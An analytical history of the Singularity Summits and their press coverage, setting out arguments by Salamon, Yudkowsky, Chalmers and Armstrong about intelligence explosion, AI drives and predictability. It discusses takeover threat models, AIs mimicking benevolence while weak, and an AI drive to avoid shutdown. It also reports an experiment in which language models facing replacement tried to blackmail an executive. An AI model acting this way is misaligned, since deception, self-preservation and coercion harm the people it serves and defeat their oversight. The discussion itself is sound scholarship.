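For the first claim, she argued that the current arrangement of matter is rarely the best one for any particular goal, so a capable agent will rearrange it. She also compared an AI to a child who hasn't chosen a career. Sleep, education and a good social network will help whether the child becomes a chemist or a doctor. For a clever enough agent, the most useful general-purpose asset is an even more intelligent system that shares its goals.

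The intelligence explosion could be sudden because software is easy to copy. Making the first digital mind would be hard, but making a second would require only another computer. Researchers could also test a change to a digital mind in minutes.

The third claim follows from the first, since most ways of rearranging a human body would kill the person. Salamon considered two reasons an AI might spare us. It might keep us as trading partners, but it could probably design better ones. It might ignore us as we ignore ants, but humans have left less of the world alone as they have found more uses for it.

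The rough transcript has "would kill us" where Salamon lists her claims and "could kill us" where she argues for this claim. Her argument supports "could". Concluding "would" also requires assuming that the AI's goals leave no room for people, that it pursues them without limit, and that nobody can stop it.

With the fourth claim she changed the problem from forecasting to engineering. She conceded that possible minds are too varied to predict as a group, but an AI builder only has to "design one mind that we can predict", just as a bridge builder doesn't need to predict how every possible structure would behave. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that ignorance about AI in general makes all planning pointless. It assumes, though, that builders can tell what a mind's goals are, and Salamon (2011) later explained why that might be hard. AIs with many different goals "would actively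 mimic safe benevolence while weak", so builders may learn very little about a mind's goals by watching it behave well.

### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

Builders who know an AI's goals still can't foresee what it will do if it is much cleverer than they are. In 2007 Yudkowsky used the chess computer Deep Blue to illustrate the event horizon claim. In 2008 he used chess to argue that a forecaster can know something useful anyway.

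In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined watching Garry Kasparov play a weaker grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky was not good enough at chess to tell the two apart by their moves. For either player's next move, he would have guessed the move that looked best to him. Yet he expected Kasparov to win. The belief that Kasparov is the better player can therefore be tested, because it predicts that the game will end in one of the many positions that count as wins for him.

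His other example was a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can predict that they will arrive, even though he can't predict a single turn. To predict this, he must know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there and knows the city.

Readers objected in the comments that there was nothing special about predicting a result without predicting the steps. One pointed out that a pinball's path is hard to calculate, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole. Another said that a thermostat keeps a room at 20°C although nobody can predict when the heating will switch on. The thermostat example arguably strengthens Yudkowsky's point, because it shows that such predictions are ordinary whenever a system steers towards a known target.

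The argument refutes the absolute form of the event horizon claim, because a forecaster who knows a superintelligence's goal can expect it to achieve that goal. But the goal may be hard to know. We know Kasparov's goal because the rules of chess define winning, and nobody has written such rules for a superintelligence. Omohundro's drives partly fill this gap, since they are intermediate goals that an agent would probably have whatever its final goal was.

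Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observed that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do in a game, but can be sure that it won't knock over the board. A superintelligence acting in the world would not be limited to the moves of a game.

The chess argument comes from Yudkowsky's writing. He posted the essay on 25 October 2008, the day of the San Jose summit, but MIRI lists no talk by him there. He may have made a similar argument on stage in other years, though the titles of his talks suggest other topics. In 2006 he spoke about AI that rewrites its own source code, according to Documenting the Coming Singularity's *The Explosion of Intelligence* (2007), and in 2009 about cognitive biases. His talks "The Challenge of Friendly AI" (2007) and "Open problems in friendly artificial intelligence" (2011) are the closest in subject. Friendly AI was his term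 for AI designed to have beneficial goals and to keep them as it improves itself.

### Chalmers's premises

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, also spoke in 2009. He examined whether human-level AI would lead to superintelligence at all. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, developed the argument at length and distinguished three senses of the word "singularity":

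- In the loose sense, it means ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences.
- In the strict sense, it is a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. Suppose each generation of machines takes two years of its own time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The generations then take 2, 1, ½, ¼ … calendar years, which add up to four, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. The laws of physics would presumably stop the process somewhere.
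- In the moderate sense, which Chalmers adopted, it is Good's intelligence explosion, with or without infinities.

The choice matters for Vinge, because unpredictability is no longer part of the definition. In the moderate sense, a singularity could be perfectly predictable.

Chalmers used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which he placed as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. His argument runs:

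1. There will be AI before long, unless something prevents it.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, unless something prevents it.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, unless something prevents it.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long, unless something prevents it.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" within decades. The exceptions cover disasters, a lack of interest and deliberate prevention.

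In support of the first premise, Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too. For the second, he argued that people can usually improve whatever method they used to build an AI. Brain emulation is an exception, because a better emulation is only a more accurate copy of the same mind. Wood (2009) reports in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* that Chalmers told the summit that simulated evolution was "where my money is".

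Chalmers's third premise depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis would fail if, for example, a 10% gain in intelligence led to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5% and so on. The whole infinite series would then raise intelligence by only about 21%. Chalmers considered diminishing returns the most serious obstacle of this kind but thought them unlikely to prevent an explosion. He noted that Alan Turing differed only modestly from an average person, yet Turing invented a computer while the average person invents nothing important. The example may exaggerate the effect of that difference, because Turing had predecessors and colleagues. AI systems now speed up the engineers who build them, as Good's loop requires, but we can't tell from that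 alone whether each gain will lead to another as large.

Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was motivation. People might decide not to build such systems, or the systems might decide not to build successors. An AI with Omohundro's drives would have a reason to build a successor, but also a reason to hesitate, because a successor with different goals would threaten its own.

If the argument works, it shows that superintelligence will exist, but not what it will do. Chalmers cautioned that even if programming ability explodes, other abilities will follow only if they are linked to it, and he found such a link easier to believe for science than for happiness. To keep the process under control, he proposed developing AI inside simulated worlds sealed off from ours. He also assumed that AIs would have goals and preferences, but admitted that they might be "so foreign that this sort of description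 is not useful", in which case the arguments from drives and from chess both fail.

### Which steps need a rational agent?

At the 2012 summit, Armstrong was very sceptical about timeline predictions but viewed this method more favourably. He considered what he called the "Omohundro-Yudkowsky thesis" the most useful philosophical prediction around. Its strong form is that highly intelligent AGIs will generally behave dangerously. Armstrong weakened this to the claim that many AGI designs could behave dangerously in unexpected ways, and added that programmers should have to convince moderate sceptics that their own design is safe. He compared the thesis to the supply-and-demand model in economics, which gives useful results although its assumptions are too simple.

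In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) found strong evidence that an AI could develop Omohundro's drives, but thought he needed several more assumptions to show that it probably would. Humans are an awkward case for his argument because they are intelligent and have goals, yet many turn down powerful careers and some avoid improving themselves.

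The inference from "irrational agents waste resources" to "AIs will become rational" is also weak. An agent that is exploitable in theory may lose very little in practice, as people do when they buy an extended warranty. It may even have good reason not to turn itself into a strict maximiser, since any value left out of the formula it maximises could be lost for good.

A deeper problem with the theorem is that any sequence of decisions maximises some utility function. The person circling between Palo Alto and Berkeley, for example, may enjoy driving. The theorem rules out very little behaviour until we add assumptions about what the agent wants. Armstrong and his co-authors identified two assumptions that the strong thesis needs: that realistic AIs will have goals simple enough for general statements to apply to nearly all of them, and that they will sacrifice anything else to those goals.

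We can still forecast a few things that many goal-directed systems would have reason to do, such as avoiding shutdown and gathering resources. Forecasts of spaceships and scrambled starlight need far more assumptions. *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*, a draft book chapter on the same subject, avoids "detailed stories about the future" for a related reason: readers start to treat an unlikely "if" as a fact.

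Researchers can now look for the drives in real AI systems. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave 16 language models access to email at a fictional company. After learning that the company planned to replace them, some of the models tried to blackmail the executive responsible. Instructions against such behaviour made the blackmail rarer but did not eliminate it. The experimenters had deliberately left the models few other options, but nobody had programmed the models to protect themselves. Their behaviour was roughly what Omohundro had predicted.

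It is weaker evidence for his reasoning. Language models learn from human writing, in which characters often fight to survive, so the models may have been imitating people rather than reasoning from a goal. Armstrong's weakened thesis holds either way, since it requires only that dangerous behaviour can appear unexpectedly. But the two explanations lead to different forecasts for a superintelligence. A system that only imitates people might stop fighting to survive if it were trained differently, while one that reasons from its goals would rediscover the behaviour.

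## How the press reported the disputes

The summits attracted a good deal of press, and Yudkowsky wrote before the 2008 event that the earlier ones had been "media successes", though not fundraising successes. Speakers used "singularity" for a date, an outcome and a limit on what people can know, and most reports mixed up these meanings. Max More, a futurist who spoke at the first summit, had said in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* that Vinge's usage left the exact definition open.

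### The first two summits

The *San Francisco Chronicle* gave an account close to Vinge's in its preview of the 2006 summit, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted. It described a "horizon beyond which we can't see" and an intelligence so powerful that people could not predict what it might do and might not be able to imagine its abilities.

Two weeks after the event, *Business 2.0* ran a very different column, *Readying a radical business plan*, on CNNMoney. It centres on Kurzweil, who predicted that the 21st century would bring 20,000 years of progress at today's rate. He called the singularity "a rupture in the fabric of human history", then said that ageing, pollution, hunger and poverty would end after it. The columnist didn't ask how he could know this, and finished by inviting readers to email their "Singularity-based business plans". Such a plan assumes that the planner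 understands what customers will want, and Vinge expected that sort of model to fail.

The column also omitted the disagreement on stage. It reported Kurzweil's forecast that people would upload their brains to computers soon after the 2020s. *Short Attention Span Theater* had described the Hofstadter cartoons against this idea, but the column did not mention them.

In 2007 the news agencies opened their reports by comparing the singularity to a black hole. Associated Press' *Techies Ponder Computers Smarter Than Us* (2007) reports the futurists' view that smarter machines will change what it means to be human "in ways almost impossible to conceive". China Daily's *Fear the machine* (2007) reprints three paragraphs of the same story under a new headline, although none of them mentions danger.

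Corwin, who blogged as an attendee, was more critical of the black hole metaphor than the reporters were. She pointed out that black holes began as theoretical objects that fitted a model of the universe, whereas there is "no corresponding AI-shaped hole in human reality". Her criticism of the metaphor is fair, but it does little to weaken Vinge's argument, which rests on the gap between animals and humans.

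In *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence*, Abate (2007) wrote that self-improving computers were "still decades away". He asked whether they would resemble Commander Data, the kindly android in *Star Trek*, or the killer machines in the film *I, Robot*. He gave readers these two familiar outcomes but very little sense that the outcome might be hard to foresee.

Bailey's report for *Reason*, which mixes reporting with his own opinions, was much fuller. He explained the event horizon along with the other two schools, and compared humans facing a superintelligence to ants facing us. But he opened by asking whether AI will decide to keep humans as pets "by 2030, or by 2050 at the latest", which combines a date with an outcome. He also quoted Yudkowsky's conclusion that the three schools "support each other" without mentioning that their strong claims conflict, as Yudkowsky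 explains in his written version. A reader could easily have thought Kurzweil's curve and Vinge's horizon were two parts of one theory.

Peter Voss's forecasts show why the conflict matters. Besides predicting AI "quite likely in less than five years", which proved wrong, he told the summit that AI would end poverty in developing countries, match 100,000 PhD scientists working on ageing around the clock, and give each of us an assistant to guide our moral choices. The event horizon claim casts doubt on his predictions of these benefits, but not on his date. Bailey wondered whether he could really ignore the suggestions of such a clever assistant, and he reported Omohundro's much darker view of self-improving AI. But he never raised Vinge's objection to Voss's forecast or to Omohundro's.

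### Kurzweil and Horgan, 2008

The organisers gave the science journalist John Horgan, a declared opponent, a place on the programme in 2008. He had written in *IEEE Spectrum* that June that the singularity was "a religious rather than a scientific vision", a line that Andrew Sullivan's blog (2008) quoted. The magazine was a partner of the summit, according to the press release copied by archerships (2008).

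There is no transcript of Horgan's exchange with Kurzweil, but two people who were there described parts of it. Wood recorded Horgan's examples of fields where progress had been flat: nuclear fusion, infectious disease, Richard Nixon's "war on cancer", gene therapy and mental illness. Kurzweil agreed that not every technology improves exponentially, but said that technologies do once they become information sciences, and that medicine was becoming one. He showed his graphs with five more years of data, up to 2007. Wood had sometimes thought that Kurzweil overstated his case, but found him clear and restrained this time.

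Wendy Grossman (2008) reported a different part of the exchange in *Will machines outsmart man?*, a *Guardian* feature. Horgan asked whether the "neural code" behind human reasoning would run on anything other than a brain. The reply Grossman quoted from Kurzweil was about consciousness instead. He predicted that a machine with emotional intelligence that could pass the Turing test (pass for human in conversation) would convince us it was conscious, but conceded that this was not philosophical proof.

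In both accounts, the two men disagree about whether the technology would work and how fast it would come, not about what a superintelligence would do or whether anyone could understand it.

Grossman was mostly interested in dates. She listed Vinge's 2030, Kurzweil's 2045 and "before 2050" from Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer. Then she gave their ages (64, 60 and 59) and suggested that the dates might be "personally significant". Four years later, Armstrong's data didn't support the idea that forecasters choose dates early enough to save them from dying.

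She also reported Kurzweil's favourite example of exponential growth. Seven years into the human genome project, scheduled to take 15, researchers had sequenced 1% of the genome, yet they finished on time. The arithmetic is right, since seven yearly doublings turn 1% into 128%.

### New York, 2009

Five accounts of the 2009 summit can be compared speaker by speaker. Myers wrote a news report for *Forbes*. *Popular Science*'s *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) is a post on Chalmers's talk. Khan (2009) wrote *Singularity Summit 2009* for his *Discover* blog, giving nearly every talk a line or two, and admitted that he went mostly to socialise. Ari Schulman covered the event live and critically for *The New Atlantis*. Zimmer interviewed outside scientists for *Can You Live Forever?*, a long feature that first appeared in *Playboy*.

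| Account | Chalmers | Salamon | Yudkowsky | Kurzweil |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Myers | An adviser to the *Matrix* films | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Machines will surpass us by 2029 |
| Popular Science | Evolve AI in a sealed simulation, then merge with it | Predicted extinction | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Khan | "Pretty funny" | AGI will come fast and be beyond our comprehension | "Most people are stupid" | The law of accelerating returns, twice |
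| The New Atlantis | Best talk of the first day | A standard "promise and peril" speech | Condescending, and wrong to leave out values | Answers only weak critics |
| Zimmer | Would an uploaded mind be conscious, and would it be you? | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Good on computers, poor on medicine |

Salamon had addressed the unpredictability objection directly, but none of the five reported it. Khan came closest but got her position almost backwards, since she had argued that people can work out some of what an AI would do. He did say that she had rushed the end and that he might have missed some points. David Wood, who attended, gave a better account on his blog the same day, summarizing her four claims and noting that they didn't depend on the details of any technology.

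In its post on Chalmers, Popular Science rightly asked what the singularity would look like. It followed his argument through several steps, including that the first AI cleverer than us might see the danger and refuse to build a successor. The post said AIs would design better ones "the second" they match us, whereas Chalmers's paper allows decades. Most usefully, the post asked why a much cleverer AI would want to merge with people at all, which Chalmers had not addressed.

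In *Forbes*, Myers paired Kurzweil's date of 2029 with a remark by the Singularity Institute's president, Michael Vassar, that humans would afterwards be "as powerless as jellyfish". The remark resembles Vinge's goldfish comparison but concerns power rather than understanding. The one sceptic she quoted, a Berkeley doctoral student who hadn't attended, objected only that human-level AI was very hard and nowhere close.

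Schulman was the most critical of the five, but his criticisms were seldom about prediction. In The New Atlantis, he objected to Yudkowsky's talk, arguing that people disagree about which threats matter, that humans are less irrational than Yudkowsky suggested, and that there is nothing wrong with spending money on football. None of these objections concerns whether the future can be foreseen. When Kurzweil remarked that inventions lose their mystery once we understand them, Schulman seemed to assume that people would understand the singularity too, and asked whether it would also come to seem mundane.

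Zimmer reported the clearest challenge to Vinge's side in any of the coverage. Kurzweil looked at his graphs and said that they belied "the common wisdom that you can't predict the future". Zimmer then checked some old predictions, which hardly anyone else covering the summits did. Kurzweil had been right that a computer would be world chess champion by 1998, and right about wireless computing. But he had also predicted in 1999 that bioengineered treatments would greatly reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease within ten years, and they had not. Sequencing of the genome was finished on schedule, but researchers still didn't know what many of the genes did. Zimmer concluded that scientific understanding doesn't keep pace with technological power. This supports Horgan's side of the 2008 debate, at least on medicine.

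Coverage was patchy partly because the speakers gave reporters few disputes to cover. Robin Hanson read the 2009 programme in advance and complained, in Overcoming Bias' *Singularity PR Dupes?*, that most of the distinguished speakers would talk about their usual subjects. He expected only Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Salamon to address the controversial claims directly, and all three were in favour. He underestimated Chalmers, but Schulman made much the same complaint after the first day. Some open dissent came from the floor. According to Khan, when the AI researcher Itamar Arel suggested that AGI might be about ten years away and asked for a show of hands, most of the audience disagreed.

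### "The Rapture for nerds"

People discussing the summits often repeated a joke by the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod, who called the singularity "the Rapture for nerds", after the moment when some Christians expect Jesus to take believers to heaven. Grossman thought the summit felt like a religious movement because speakers connected the singularity with immortality and a cure for every other problem. Horgan was harsher in a 2009 essay that Zimmer quotes, calling it "an apocalyptic cult masquerading as science".

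TechNewsWorld's *Technological Singularity*, an opinion column on the 2008 event, reports that an audience member asked the economist James Miller, one of the summit's speakers, how belief in the singularity differed from Christian belief in the end of time. Miller saw no real difference. He joked that believers in the singularity should avoid driving to conferences, much as Christians should avoid adultery. His point was that anyone who expects paradise soon has a lot to lose by dying first. Schulman agreed with a reader who made the same comparison, but added in The New Atlantis that transhumanists hope to bring about their Rapture themselves instead of relying on God.

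The comparison to religion fits Kurzweil much better than Vinge. Miller's joke works only if believers know that paradise is coming, and Vinge held that nobody knows what will come. The claim that the singularity is unfalsifiable is also too broad, because Voss gave a date that has since passed. Even when people hold a belief for religious reasons, that doesn't make the belief false.

IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture*, the editorial that introduced the magazine's special issue, shows how the comparison could draw attention away from the argument. It grants in passing that life beyond the event horizon might be nice but that "by definition, you can't know for sure". It then turns to attacking Kurzweil's promise of immortality, partly by asserting that "we all know it's wrong". The editorial also concedes that conscious machines are "a matter of time", so its main disagreement with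 him is about timing and about uploading in particular.

### From 2010 to 2012

Little of the later coverage deals with unpredictability, but it includes the best statement of the dispute. The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds*, a feature on the 2010 summit, quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel on the difference between Kurzweil and Vinge. Goertzel said that Kurzweil foresaw a gentler singularity, a future much like today but without disease or scarcity, while for Vinge "all bets are off" once there is a being ten times as smart as us. Goertzel leaned towards Vinge, and thought that Kurzweil and others played down "the irreducible uncertainty of creating things massively more capable than us". He treated the date as a separate question and was just as uncertain about it, saying that neither 2015 nor 2100 would shock him much.

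The rest of the feature doesn't build on the distinction. Its glossary defines the singularity as the point at which accelerating technology profoundly changes human existence, then gives two dates. The Independent did profile two doubters. Max More said that futurism should be about scenarios and not predictions, which was also Vinge's advice. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, found the singularity "a bit Californian" and thought AI was still too far from being dangerous for anyone to analyse the dangers properly. The feature also profiled the environmentalist writer Stewart Brand, who thought the Rapture label was correct.

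*TIME* put the singularity on its cover on 21 February 2011. The title of Lev Grossman's story, *2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal*, combines a predicted date with a predicted outcome. The Week's *TIME's report on our robotic future* reduced the story to five predictions, including that people would bring the dead back to life. In the *TIME* story, Kurzweil and his critics argue about whether he underestimates the complexity of the brain, so their dispute is again about feasibility.

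Foresight Institute's *Time magazine cover article on the Singularity, Ray Kurzweil, AI and nanotechnology* (2011) approvingly quotes Grossman's defense of the whole subject, that the singularity is no more science fiction than a weather forecast is. But forecasters have checked a great many weather forecasts against the next day's weather, whereas nobody has ever checked a forecast of life after superintelligence.

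The writer who put Vinge's problem to Kurzweil in print was an amateur, Hamdan Azhar, a data scientist who attended the 2012 summit and wrote Mic's *Human Immortality* in the first person. He had heard Kurzweil argue that health, wealth and happiness would keep improving exponentially after the singularity. Azhar wondered how anyone can know that these trends will continue if the singularity is a break in history, and whether the word itself obliges us to say "I don't know." He suspected that people fill the unknowable with their hopes. This version of the religious comparison is more interesting than MacLeod's because it begins from Vinge's claim.

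Azhar found Kurzweil at the party that evening and asked whether the trends would continue. Kurzweil said they would and confirmed that this was a prediction. He gave no reason for it, and his graphs could not have justified it, because all their data came from a time when humans were the most intelligent minds.
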